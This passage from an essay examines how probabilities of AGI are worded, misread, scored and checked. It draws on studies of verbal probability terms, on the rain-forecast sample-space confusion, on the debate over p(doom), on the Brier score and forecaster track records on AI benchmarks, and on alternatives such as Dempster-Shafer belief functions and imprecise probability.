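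Whether people mention the top or the bottom of a range also depends on who is listening. Juanchich and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants told someone letting a flat the highest price it could fetch, but told someone looking for a flat the lowest price it could cost. By analogy, a speaker with a single forecast might tell a government that AGI could arrive by 2030 and tell a worried employee that it could take until 2080.

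These participants' answers might be defensible if they meant a range. "Will last 1.5 hours" could mean at least 1.5 hours, which was true of nearly all the batteries. This defence fails for "can last 3.5 hours", because only about a tenth of the batteries lasted that long. When Juanchich and colleagues tested the explanation, only a minority of people read such predictions as limits of a range, and those who did gave no higher probabilities than the others. Forecasters of AGI can avoid the ambiguity by saying "by 2040", which clearly includes earlier dates.

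However, the preference for extremes seems to come from particular words, such as "can" and "possible". Earlier experimenters had chosen the probability word themselves and asked people only for the outcome. Juanchich and colleagues asked 114 British residents to supply both, in the first of eight experiments whose hypotheses they had registered in advance. They discarded more than a quarter of the sentences, which made no sense. In the rest, people chose extreme values in only 12 of 78 predictions about batteries and 11 of 71 about shrinking jeans. Most chose the middle value, which was also the most common.

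But people overestimated the probability of the outcomes they had chosen, even those in the middle. In later experiments, they judged middle predictions to be more useful and extreme ones more interesting. This suggests that a very early date for AGI may attract more readers than a forecaster's most probable date, even if they would find the probable date more useful.

"Can" may also convey different probabilities for good and bad outcomes. *Interpretations of "can" and "will" in Consumer Communication About Risks and Benefits* (Filkukova and Teigen) reports five experiments with messages about products such as cosmetics and drugs. People thought that side effects that "can" happen were more frequent than the intended benefits. If the same is true of AI, "AGI can cause a catastrophe" will sound more probable than "AGI can cure diseases", even when the speaker considers them equally probable.

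### Likely, certain and not quite certain

When a quantity can take many values, ordinary readers sometimes call an outcome "likely" even though its probability is low, so the word is less safe than it seems beside "could". Some organisations have given it an official meaning. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses it for probabilities of at least 66%. In *What is a “likely” amount?* (Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre, 2022), participants saw how probable various costs were for a highway. Costs between 100 and 110 million dollars had a probability of 16%, yet 79% of participants called them likely. Few said the same about the highest or lowest costs, although each of these groups also had a probability of 16%. Teigen and colleagues conclude that people call an outcome likely when it is typical, whatever its probability.

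Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 16% probability of arriving between 2040 and 2044 and a lower probability of arriving in any other five-year period. The highway result suggests that the forecaster might say "AGI is likely to arrive in the early 2040s" while being 84% sure that it won't arrive then.

Words also direct attention towards an event or away from it. Teigen describes two forecasters, one who says it is "possible" that the oil price will reach $20 and one who says it is "not quite certain". Two thirds of the people he asked thought the second forecaster had a higher probability in mind. But when he told another group that the price did reach $20, two thirds said the first forecaster had been more right. So if AGI arrives by 2040, people may give more credit to someone who said this was possible than to someone who said it was not quite certain, even though the second person was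 probably more confident.

The same choice arises with small probabilities. A forecaster who gives AGI by 2030 a 10% probability can call it "unlikely" or say there is "a small probability" of it. Teigen reports that people tend to disregard events that climate scientists call unlikely, and recommends speaking of a low probability instead. In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, people who imagined a scientist describing a rise in temperature at a round-table discussion more often thought the scientist was disagreeing if the wording was negative. It seems plausible that "AGI by 2030 is unlikely" also sounds like an objection to other forecasters, while "a small probability" sounds like a reason to prepare.

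Adding "certain" can also make a claim less believable. Participants found a plain statement that Jack has two cars more believable than one that it is certain he has two. Teigen suggests that mentioning certainty hints that somebody has disputed the claim. By the same reasoning, "AGI is possible" might persuade more people than "it is certain that AGI is possible".

### Thirty percent of what?

Numbers avoid some of these problems, but people can agree on a number and still disagree about what it is a percentage of. *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues, 2005) describes a psychiatrist who warned patients that Prozac gave them a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. He meant that three to five of every ten patients would have one. Many patients thought something would go wrong in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters.

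In the autumn of 2002, Gigerenzer and colleagues asked 750 people in public places what "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" means. They surveyed 103 people in New York, 117 in Amsterdam, 219 in Berlin, 203 in Milan and 108 in Athens. The choices were rain in 30% of the region, rain for 30% of the time, or rain on 30% of days like tomorrow, which is what meteorologists mean. About two thirds of the New Yorkers chose the meteorologists' meaning, but only between a fifth and a third of the people in each European city did. People in all four European cities most often chose "for 30% of the time" and most often picked "30% of days" as the worst answer.

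Some people gave other meanings in their own words. Several in New York and Berlin thought the forecast meant that three out of ten meteorologists expected rain. A woman in Berlin thought it meant that 30 of every 100 clouds would be black.

These are disagreements about the sample space. A forecast of AGI invites similar ones, although the right-hand column below is a guess about how people might misread it:

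| What the 30% is a share of | "30% chance of rain tomorrow" | "30% chance of AGI by 2040" |
|---|---|---|
| Ways things could turn out | It rains on three in ten days like tomorrow | AGI exists by 2040 in cases that together have a 30% probability |
| The extent of the event | It rains in 30% of the region | AI can do 30% of jobs by 2040 |
| Experts | Three in ten meteorologists expect rain | Three in ten researchers expect AGI by 2040 |

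Someone who takes a 30% chance of rain to mean that it will rain in 30% of the region believes that rain is certain and is unsure only about where. Similarly, someone who takes a 30% chance of AGI to mean 30% of jobs would treat a large change as certain, even though the forecaster thinks AGI will probably not exist by the forecast date. People can also easily confuse a probability of AGI with a share of experts, because news reports publish both kinds of percentage.

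The misunderstanding doesn't always affect decisions much. Gigerenzer and colleagues also asked how high the chance of rain would have to be before people took an umbrella on an hour-long errand. The average threshold was 55.9% among those who chose "days", 53.5% among those who chose "time" and 50.6% among those who chose "region". A misreading would probably matter more to someone choosing a career or a pension based on a forecast about AGI, but the umbrella results don't show how large that effect would be.

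People who had spent more of their lives with percentages in weather reports were only slightly more likely to choose "days", the correct answer (the correlation was 0.2). Most people in Amsterdam chose something else, even though forecasts there had included percentages since 1975. Simply publishing more percentages about AGI is therefore unlikely to teach the public what they mean.

Other studies of rain forecasts also found confusion, but not always the same kind. In 1980, Allan Murphy and colleagues gave 79 residents of Eugene, Oregon, mostly college students, four options for what a 30% chance of rain means. Of these residents, 56% thought it was the probability of rain somewhere in the forecast area, while 39% correctly chose the probability of rain at a particular point. The "time" and "area" options drew 3% each. Gigerenzer and colleagues note that the two popular options were longer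 and more carefully worded than the others, which may partly explain the difference. The psychologist Susan Joslyn and colleagues later asked 450 college students about rain forecasts. According to Begley's *20 chance of rain 100 chance of innumeracy*, Joslyn said that only about half the population knows what such a forecast means. The share of people who misunderstand therefore seems to depend on the wording and on whom researchers ask.

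Gigerenzer and colleagues recommend that forecasters always say what their percentage refers to. A weather forecast could add that it rains on three out of ten occasions when meteorologists make this prediction. This is harder for AGI because there is no long series of similar cases to count. In 1971, Murphy and Robert Winkler defined a 30% forecast for a single day to mean that the forecaster would be equally happy with $3 for sure or $10 if it rains. This definition uses a fair betting price, so it also works for AGI. A forecaster could add, "I think a ticket that pays £1 if AGI exists by the end of 2040 is worth 30p. I don't mean that AI will do 30% of jobs, or that 30% of experts expect AGI."

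### "I am 80% sure" and "there is an 80% chance"

People who agree on the sample space may still disagree about whether a percentage describes the speaker or the world. Ülkümen, Fox and Malle (2016), in *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty*, argue that everyday English partly marks this difference. "I'm 75% sure the Amazon is longer than the Nile" sounds natural because someone could look up the answer. But "I'm 75% sure I'll get at least one head in two tosses of a fair coin" sounds odd, and most people would speak of a 75% chance instead. Ülkümen and colleagues predicted that speakers use "sure", "confident" and "certain" mainly for epistemic uncertainty (missing knowledge), and "chance", "likely" and "probability" mainly for aleatory uncertainty (randomness).

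This pattern appeared in *New York Times* articles from 2008 and 2009, and also when participants were asked which wording suited various events. In another study, listeners drew different conclusions from "sure" and "chance" even when the event was the same. They took "sure" to mean that the speaker had thought about this particular case and felt they knew the answer, and "chance" to mean that the speaker had considered how often such things happen. The wording of a question also affected whether people gave more weight to the particular case or to how often such things happen when they chose a number.

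If this applies to AI, "I'm 70% sure that AGI is possible" is a natural way to talk about a settled but unknown fact. A journalist who changes it to "there is a 70% chance that AGI is possible" may lead readers to think the number comes from a record of similar cases.

*There is a 60% probability, but I am 70% certain* (Løhre and Teigen, 2016) compared statements about the speaker, such as "I am 70% certain", with impersonal ones, such as "It is 70% certain" or "There is a 70% probability". People thought the impersonal wording signalled more reliable estimates of how long a task would take. But most of the five studies either used "certain" in both versions or changed it along with the subject of the sentence, so they couldn't separate the effect of "certain" or "probability" from that of "I am" or "there is".

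Fox and Ülkümen (2017), in *Comment on Løhre & Teigen (2016)*, separately varied whether a sentence was personal or impersonal and whether it used a word like "sure" or one like "chance". They recruited 192 people online to rate eight sentences, all of which gave an 80% probability of rain the next day. One scale ran from 1, the speaker's own opinion, to 4, objective facts, computation or consensus. "I'd say there is an 80% chance" averaged 1.81 and "There is an 80% chance" averaged 3.01. Over all eight sentences, impersonal wording raised the average rating by 0.99 points, and the choice between "sure" and "chance" words made no significant difference.

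The other scale measured how the speaker seemed to be reasoning. It ran from 1 (today's signs mostly point to rain) to 4 (rain usually follows signs like today's). "Chance" and "probability" scored 0.13 points higher than "sure" and "certain", and impersonal wording had no significant effect. Fox and Ülkümen conclude that neither feature of language is more important, because each affects a different judgment. That seems fair, but the effect on this scale is small, and they acknowledge that the idea behind the scale is hard to explain to participants.

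The larger effect supports a more confident prediction about AI. "There is a 54% chance of AGI by 2040" will probably sound like a calculation or a consensus, and "I'd say there is a 54% chance" like one person's opinion. Both usually express the same credence, and adding "I'd say" would make it clearer that the number is a credence. But speakers have a reason to leave it out. Løhre and Teigen (2020), in *How to admit uncertainty and still be trusted*, found that people more readily accepted a decision maker's uncertainty about an outcome when the decision maker said "It is uncertain" rather than "I am uncertain".

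The title of Løhre and Teigen's 2016 paper is itself a sentence that an AI forecaster might say. If someone is sure that the chance of AGI by 2040 is 60%, and has no inadmissible evidence, the Principal Principle requires a credence of 60%, so being 70% certain of AGI would be a mistake. But the person may mean that they are 70% certain of the estimate. Suppose they give the other 30% to the hypothesis that the chance is only 20%. Their credence in AGI by 2040 should then be

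0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.48.

This answer, 48%, appears nowhere in the sentence. An interviewer who wants a forecast should ask for it directly.

The kind of uncertainty may affect people's numbers as well as their words. David Tannenbaum, Craig Fox and Gülden Ülkümen reported in 2017 that people give probabilities closer to 0% or 100% when they see their uncertainty as epistemic. People might therefore exaggerate more about whether AGI is achievable, which is a purely epistemic question, than about whether it will arrive by 2040. For example, someone might give a 90% probability that AGI is achievable when their evidence supports 80%, but give a well-judged 54% for AGI by 2040. Dividing 54% by 90% gives a 60% probability that somebody builds AGI by 2040 if it is achievable, but the correct figure is 0.54 / 0.8, or 67.5%.

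### How the listed answers change the number

How a question divides the future into cases can affect the answers. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen reported in 2005 that people's probabilities tend towards an even split over the cases listed. Psychologists call this partition dependence. It resembles the principle of indifference, but people do it unintentionally, and even when they know something about the subject.

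This drift could affect a forecast of AGI. Suppose someone, on reflection, gives AGI a 40% probability by the end of 2040, but each of their probabilities moves a fifth of the way towards an even split when they answer a survey. The one-fifth figure is invented.

| Cases that the question lists | AGI by 2040 under an even split | Answer for AGI by 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| By 2040; after 2040; never | 33% | 39% |
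| By 2040; not by 2040 | 50% | 42% |
| By 2030; 2031–2035; 2036–2040; not by 2040 | 75% | 47% |

The answer ranges from 39% to 47% even though the person's considered opinion stays the same. Respondents would also tend to give "never" a higher probability when a survey lists it as a separate case than when they have to think of it themselves. Survey designers can test for this by giving random groups different lists and comparing the totals for the same event.

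## Whether such a probability can be checked, and what could replace it

Some critics argue that even with better wording and better lists of answers, people shouldn't base important decisions on these percentages, because nobody can tell a good estimate from a bad one. These critics are usually discussing the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, which people in the field call p(doom). Only part of their argument applies to the probability that AGI is achievable.

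### The case against the numbers

Suppose two researchers announced an 80% probability that aliens will land on Earth in the next ten years. You would ask for their evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, use this example to argue that a probability has no authority of its own. They add that governments owe the public an explanation for costly policies, so a forecaster who influences a government has to supply one. In their view there are only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and all three fail for extinction caused by AI:

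- Past cases. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the answer by 20%. No past event resembles extinction by AI closely enough.
- Theory. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but thousands of small impacts and some physics let scientists work out how rare the large ones are. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and politics.
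- Judgment. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts gave extinction from AI by 2100 a probability of at least 12%, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave it almost none. They had spent months trying to persuade one another.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an excellent record may not justify trusting a forecaster who gives no explanation, because skill at predicting elections may not carry over to a completely different subject, and a record barely shows whether someone exaggerates tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. The first always reports it, and the second does too, except when it is below 1%, in which case they report 1%. If forecasts are scored by their squared distance from the outcome, Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take around a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that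 the first forecaster scores better.

That figure is so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, and luck with the questions far outweighs the difference in skill. If both answer the same questions, a similar calculation gives about 80,000, or about 800 if every question concerns a risk below 1%. Exaggeration of tiny risks is therefore hard, but possible, to detect.

Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* raises the more basic objection that a p(doom) of 30% describes only the speaker's state of mind. If AI goes well, the speaker can point to the other 70%, and if it goes badly, to the 30%. The essay concludes that because the number can't be wrong about the world, it tells you nothing about it. It contrasts this with a figure from 1662, when the London merchant John Graunt used parish records to work out that about 36 of every 100 children died before their sixth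 birthday. Anyone could check his figure against the same records.

Neither outcome would refute the 30%, but the same is true of a 17% forecast of a ceasefire. The essay accepts that such a forecast is useful if the forecaster has given 17% to hundreds of other events and about 17% of them happened. Its real objection is that p(doom) doesn't belong to a series like that. A report of someone's state of mind can also tell you something about the world. An engineer who is 30% confident that a bridge will collapse is describing a state of mind, and most people would use that information and take another route.

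### What carries over to AGI

Estimates of whether advanced AI is achievable, like estimates of whether AI will cause human extinction, lack similar past cases to draw on, because of the reference class problem. The objection that there is no theory to draw on applies only partly to achievability. Narayanan and Kapoor's example of a weak theory is the assumption that AGI would need about as much computation as a human brain, which is close to the starting point of Cotra's model. But the brain does show that physics allows human-level intelligence, and there is no comparable demonstration that AI can cause human extinction.

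The argument about tiny risks mostly doesn't apply to AGI, since few people give it a probability below 1%. It does apply to people who say they are nearly certain that AGI is achievable, because a track record can hardly be used to distinguish a 1% doubt from a one-in-a-million doubt.

The greatest difference is that people will probably be around to see whether a forecast of AGI comes true. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones for a similar reason, which is that success in predicting several milestones is evidence that a forecaster can predict others. But they object to the definitions. When they wrote, Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% probability to "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed, but only because the question defined parity by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, a definition they thought too weak to matter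 much for policy.

### Why people still use numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with the blogger Scott Alexander that there is nothing wrong in principle with giving a probability to a unique event. In the Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, Alexander imagines experts who study whether people can land on Mars by 2050 and conclude that it is "very unlikely". Landing on Pluto or reaching the Andromeda Galaxy by then is also very unlikely, but the three are not equally unlikely. The word "unlikely" covers both 5% and 25%, though a space agency might act differently on each.

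He also answers the complaint that people who give a number are pretending to know more than they do. The probability of heads is 50% for a fair coin, and also for a coin you know is biased if you have no idea which way. Similarly, he says, "no" is the right answer both to whether vaccines cause autism, which dozens of studies have examined, and to whether drinking monkey blood does, which nobody has studied. If you want to know how much evidence someone has, you can ask. That is fair in conversation, but people who read a survey can't question its respondents.

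Alexander's strongest example is Samotsvety, a team of leading forecasters. If they give a 17% probability that a president will be impeached, an oil trader who relies on their numbers will do better over time than one who adds 5% to each of them. If someone still denies that 17% is a real probability, Alexander offers to call it a "shmrobability" and go on using it in the same way. The Cosmos Institute essay replies that people should stop multiplying the number by the stakes if it is rough shorthand, and should hold it to a serious standard if it is a serious input to policy.

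Alexander's example shows that some people produce useful probabilities for one-off political events, where they have long track records. He admits that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly, but says that a lightly held opinion is still best expressed as a number. That seems right, but the number only makes the opinion clear, and we need scores to judge whether the opinion is accurate.

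### Scoring a credence

The usual score for a yes-or-no forecast is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the same squared distance from the truth that the accuracy argument for coherent credences used. For a credence c and an outcome o (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't),

Brier score = (c − o)².

A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Someone who says 50% gets 0.25 whatever the outcome. For a series of questions, you average the scores.

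The 2022 tournament asked when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this result a probability of 2.3% and experts had given it 8.6%. Their scores are

(0.023 − 1)² = 0.955 and (0.086 − 1)² = 0.835.

Both scores are bad, and the superforecasters' is worse. If no AI had reached the standard, the superforecasters would have scored slightly better, about 0.001 against 0.007.

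Nothing in this calculation refers to an objective chance. It needs only what people believed and what happened, so it works even if the result was already inevitable in 2022. The score also gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Suppose your credence is c but you report r. By your own lights, you should expect a score of

c(1 − r)² + (1 − c)r² = (r − c)² + c(1 − c).

The second term on the right-hand side doesn't depend on r, and the first term is smallest when r equals c. So you expect the best score if you report what you believe.

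A single score is weak evidence, because a good forecaster will sometimes give 8.6% to an event that happens. Over many questions, forecasters also get better average scores if they can tell which events are more likely. Suppose that 50 of 100 events happen. One forecaster gives every event 50% and averages 0.25. Another gives 80% to half of the events, of which 40 happen, and 20% to the other half, of which 10 happen. Both are perfectly calibrated, since events happen as often as they predict, but the second forecaster has a better average of 0.16.

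### What nobody can score

The Brier score needs an outcome, and the claim that AGI is achievable may never have one. Setting aside lucky successes, compare two futures:

| Forecast | Someone builds AGI in 2038 | Nobody has built AGI by 2041 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone builds AGI by the end of 2040 | True | False |
| AGI is achievable by the end of 2040 | True | Unknown |
| AGI is achievable at some time | True | Unknown |

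Unless somebody finds a theory that rules AGI out, the claim that it is "achievable at some time" can be confirmed but never refuted. Adding a date doesn't fully solve the problem, because developers might be able to build AGI by 2040 and decide not to. The HLMI survey has this problem because it told researchers to think about feasibility. If 2047 arrives without such machines, a respondent can still say that somebody could have built them.

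Scoring forecasts only if AGI is built also gives forecasters no reason to be honest. They get the best Brier score by reporting 100%, whatever they believe. Bets on whether AGI is achievable can likewise be settled in only one way. A ticket that pays £1 if AGI is achievable might pay out one day, but the seller will never be able to declare it worthless.

Therefore, only forecasts of whether AGI will arrive by a given date can be scored whatever happens, and they test only part of what people think. Anna and Ben both gave 54% for 2040, so they will get identical scores in 2041 however much they disagree about whether AGI is achievable.

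Nearer events offer an indirect test. Suppose that Maya is 80% confident that AGI is achievable and Tom is 20% confident. Each states a probability that, by the end of 2030, an AI system will complete a six-month engineering project without help. They also say how confident they would then be that AGI is achievable:

| | Maya | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that a system completes the project | 70% | 10% |
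| Confidence that AGI is achievable, if it does | 90% | 65% |
| Confidence that AGI is achievable, if it doesn't | 57% | 15% |

Their answers are consistent with their starting credences. For Tom, 0.1 × 0.65 + 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.2. If a system completes the project, Maya scores 0.09 and Tom scores 0.81. The scores show whose view of AI led to the better prediction, but they don't prove that AGI is achievable. Tom has also committed in advance to raising his credence to 65% if the project is completed, so he can't decide afterwards that it never mattered.

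### How accurate forecasters have been

Sarma and colleagues cite a 2015 analysis by Armstrong and Sotala of 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. The experts' predictions were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions." The result is mainly of historical interest, because most such predictions were informal and had vague targets.

Modern forecasters answer precise questions tied to specific dates. The 2022 tournament had 172 questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 to have known answers. Four of those 38 were about AI progress, one on the Mathematical Olympiad and three on standard tests of language models. The table gives the probabilities that people had assigned to the results that occurred.

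| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (academic knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold standard at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected much slower progress. Anyone who underestimated language models in general would probably have got all four wrong, so the four mistakes are not independent. The forecasters were not pessimistic about all technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

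The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change, but the median of their forecasts was considerably more accurate. The institute also found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their views on long-term risks, so short-term records don't yet show whose long-term forecasts to trust.

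The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) reports another underestimate. In late 2025, the median expert on its LEAP panel expected the best AI system to solve 14% of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress. But a reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and the best earlier models had already solved three between them. The experts were clearly too cautious, but a difference of two problems is too small to tell by how much.

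Another of the panel's forecasts can soon be checked. In spring 2026, the panel forecast the length of the longest software task that AI systems would be able to complete 80% of the time at the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert needs. When the panel made its forecasts, the longest such task took about an hour and a half. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public.

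Other comparisons mostly agree that AI has progressed faster than forecast. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Developments those leaders expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd says his own forecasts from March 2025 were also too slow.

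However, some forecasters predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, is a detailed scenario of extremely rapid AI progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo checked their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they predicted. In July 2026 they raised this estimate to about 75%. The forecasters' 2025 predictions described in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* were about right on test scores and too low on company revenue.

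We can reasonably suspect that typical expert dates for AI milestones are somewhat late. But subtracting a fixed number of years from every AGI forecast would be a mistake, because the errors concern tests that AI systems could pass without being close to AGI. The errors are also about speed, and someone who predicts too late a date for every test can still be right that AGI has an obstacle nobody will overcome.

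AI systems have become good forecasters, but that doesn't remove the difficulty. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that specialised systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, and that nobody knows how far this skill extends to other kinds. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

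### Belief and Plausibility

If one number hides how much a person knows, perhaps we should ask for more than one. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends also asking how strong the evidence is that an event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

He explains the idea with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its sides. One has a star and two are blank. You haven't seen the other three. Lohn gives three answers about the next roll:

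- The probability of a star is 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star.
- The Belief in a star is 1/6, because you know of only one star among six sides.
- The Plausibility of a star is 4/6, because you can rule out only the two blank sides.

Belief and Plausibility are technical terms from a theory that Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s. Lohn writes a person's position as three numbers that add up to 1: C, the certainty that the event will happen; N, the certainty that it won't; and I, ignorance. Then

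Belief = C, Plausibility = C + I, probability = C / (C + N).

For the die, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6], and the probability is 1/6 divided by 3/6, which is 1/3.

Very different triplets can give the same probability. Take [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996]:

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75) = 0.25

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.003) = 0.25.

In the first case, the person has all the evidence they need, and a quarter of it favours the event. In the second, the person has almost no evidence, so raising C from 0.001 to 0.003 would raise the probability from 25% to 50%. The best argument for Lohn's questions is that a policymaker would want to know which of these people they were talking to.

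The formula for probability is less convincing. It assumes that the sides you haven't seen have the same mix of stars and blanks as the ones you have. Lohn describes it as treating ignorance like an even chance, but if each unseen side has an even chance of being a star, the probability of rolling one is 1/6 + 1/2 × 3/6 = 5/12, or about 42%. The even-chance assumption also raises the second triplet's probability from 25% to 49.9%, because when ignorance is large, the probability depends almost entirely on what you assume about the unseen sides.

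The probability that a star is possible is 1, because you have seen one on the die. Lohn's wording is therefore misleading when he presents 4/6 as an answer to whether a star *could* come up. The 4/6 is the highest chance of a star that the die might have, which it would have if all three unseen sides had stars, and belief, 1/6, is the lowest chance.

Anyone who applied these terms to AGI could easily make the same mistake. A Plausibility of 0.997 for AGI means that almost nothing the person knows counts against AGI being achievable, not that AGI is 99.7% likely to be achievable. Someone who knows nothing has the triplet [0, 0, 1], and so gives a Plausibility of 1 both to AGI being achievable and to its being impossible.

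Belief works best when you can judge the reliability of a source but not the claim itself. In Lohn's courtroom example, a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard. The testimony supports his guilt to degree 0.8, but the remaining 0.2 is not evidence of innocence, since an unreliable witness may still be right. Similarly, in the earlier AGI example, someone who was 80% sure that the evolutionary argument is sound also had to say how likely AGI would be if it weren't. With Lohn's method, they can skip that second estimate and give a Belief of 0.8 and a Plausibility of 1.

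Now add an argument for impossibility that they think is 5% likely to be sound. If the two judgments are independent, there are four combinations:

| For AGI | Against AGI | Weight | Supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound (0.8) | Unsound (0.95) | 0.76 | Achievable |
| Unsound (0.2) | Sound (0.05) | 0.01 | Impossible |
| Unsound (0.2) | Unsound (0.95) | 0.19 | Neither |
| Sound (0.8) | Sound (0.05) | 0.04 | Contradiction |

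Two sound arguments can't have opposite conclusions, so the case in the last row can't occur. Dempster's rule removes that row and divides the others by 0.96, which gives a Belief of 0.79. Yager's rule counts the 0.04 as ignorance and leaves the Belief at 0.76. The Plausibility is 0.99 either way.

The rules don't always agree so closely. Suppose one expert gives a 99% probability that AGI arrives in the 2030s and 1% that it never does, while another gives 99% to the 2080s and 1% to never. "Never" is the only outcome both experts consider possible, so Dempster's rule gives it a Belief of 1, meaning that AGI will certainly never arrive. This is a version of a paradox that the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh made famous. Yager's rule gives "never" a Belief of 0.0001 and assigns the remaining 0.9999 to ignorance, which is more sensible but not very helpful.

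The result also depends on what people mean by their answers. In another of Lohn's examples, two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the remaining percentage represents ignorance for both experts, their combined Belief is 0.32. If it represents certainty that there will be no catastrophe, Dempster's rule gives 0.042. Lohn calls these varied and sometimes strange outcomes an important shortcoming. He also says that policymakers should be as sceptical of experts' Beliefs as of their probabilities, and that his main aim is to communicate risk better, not to measure it more accurately. His questions may well improve communication, but they don't solve the problem of checking the answers.

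### Possibility theory and sets of probabilities

Another option on Lohn's list is possibility theory, which Zadeh introduced in 1978. It gives each case a degree of possibility from 0 (ruled out) to 1 (no surprise), and at least one case must get 1. The possibility of a group of cases is the highest possibility in the group, not the sum. The necessity of an event is 1 minus the possibility that it does not happen.

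Suppose a forecaster assigns a possibility of 1 to AGI becoming achievable by 2040, 0.8 to its becoming achievable later, and 0.3 to its never being achievable. "Achievable at some time" then has possibility 1 and necessity 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. Splitting "never" into several cases, such as "physics forbids it" and "no budget is ever enough", doesn't change these values, because the highest possibility among those cases is still 0.3. Possibility theory therefore avoids a problem with dividing probability evenly among the listed cases, where a longer list changes the answer.

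In possibility theory, giving AGI by 2040 a possibility of 1 means that it wouldn't surprise the forecaster. The number doesn't measure whether AGI is possible, and a physicist who found a good argument against AGI could lower it. The theory also can't express how much more likely one unsurprising outcome is than another. Someone who would be surprised by neither a star nor a blank on Lohn's die gives both a possibility of 1 and a necessity of 0, even though they have seen twice as many blanks as stars.

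A third approach, which philosophers call imprecise probability, uses a set of ordinary probabilities instead of a single one. For the die, the set would contain every probability of a star from 1/6 to 4/6. If a ticket pays £1 for a star, a person with this set would buy it for up to about 17p, sell it for 67p or more, and do neither at prices in between.

New evidence changes each probability in the set by Bayes' rule. For someone whose probabilities that AGI is achievable run from 10% to 90%, seeing a result that is ten times as likely if AGI is achievable as if it isn't changes the range to 53% to 99%. But someone who starts with every probability between 0% and 100% will still have that full range afterwards, however strong the evidence is. To learn anything, a person has to exclude some extreme probabilities at the start, and choosing which ones is as much a matter of judgment as choosing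 a single number.

### Deciding without one number

Defenders of ordinary probabilities, often called Bayesians, reply that a decision still needs some way to weigh the outcomes. Suppose a city can spend £30 million now on a training scheme that will save it £100 million if someone builds AGI by the end of 2040, and nothing otherwise. If only the expected cost matters, the scheme is worth funding when the probability of AGI by then is above 30%. The city's advisers agree only that this probability is between 20% and 60%.

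The range doesn't settle the question, so the city needs another rule. If it assumes the worst, doing nothing has an expected cost of £60 million, and it should buy the scheme. If it assumes the best, doing nothing costs £20 million, and it shouldn't. It could also give some weight w to the worst case and the rest to the best:

60w + 20(1 − w) = 30, so w = 1/4.

If the city gives the worst case more than a quarter of the weight, it buys the scheme, just as it would if it thought the probability was above 30%. A Bayesian will say that the city might as well discuss the probability openly. A supporter of ranges can answer that the city may choose to be careful without believing that AGI is likely. That seems a good reason to report the range as well as the choice, but the city still has to choose.

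Some critics want to do without probabilities altogether. *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology* describes a method in which people propose actions, criticise them, repeat this roughly in proportion to the decision's importance, and then choose the action that best survives criticism. This could improve almost any decision. But critics could object that the training scheme wastes £30 million if AGI never comes, or that doing nothing costs £100 million if AGI arrives in 2038. To decide which criticism is more serious, people have to consider how likely each future is, even if they never state a number.

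Planners can sometimes act without a precise probability. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense for a wide range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. A reader replied that such policies should also help if the risk is high. The Cosmos Institute essay suggests cheap, reversible steps, with larger commitments only after visible milestones. Sarma and colleagues want governments to prepare for several scenarios instead of debating exact probabilities, as defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan.

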